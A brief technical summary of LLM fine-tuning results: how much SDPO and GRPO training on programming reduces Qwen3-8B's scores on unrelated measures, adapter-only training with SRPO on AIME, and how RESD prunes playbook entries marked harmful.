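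Training on one set of tasks can weaken other abilities, although SDPO caused only a small loss. After training on programming, Qwen3-8B's average on four unrelated measures fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO. Training only an adapter, which developers can later discard, reduces accuracy only slightly. With SRPO, a model trained this way scored 71.7% on AIME, compared with 73.3% when all the weights were trained, and training needed about a third of the memory.

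RESD deletes a playbook entry once its "harmful" marks equal or outnumber its "helpful" ones, so the teacher stops reading it. Deleting the entry does not undo the changes it has already caused in the weights.
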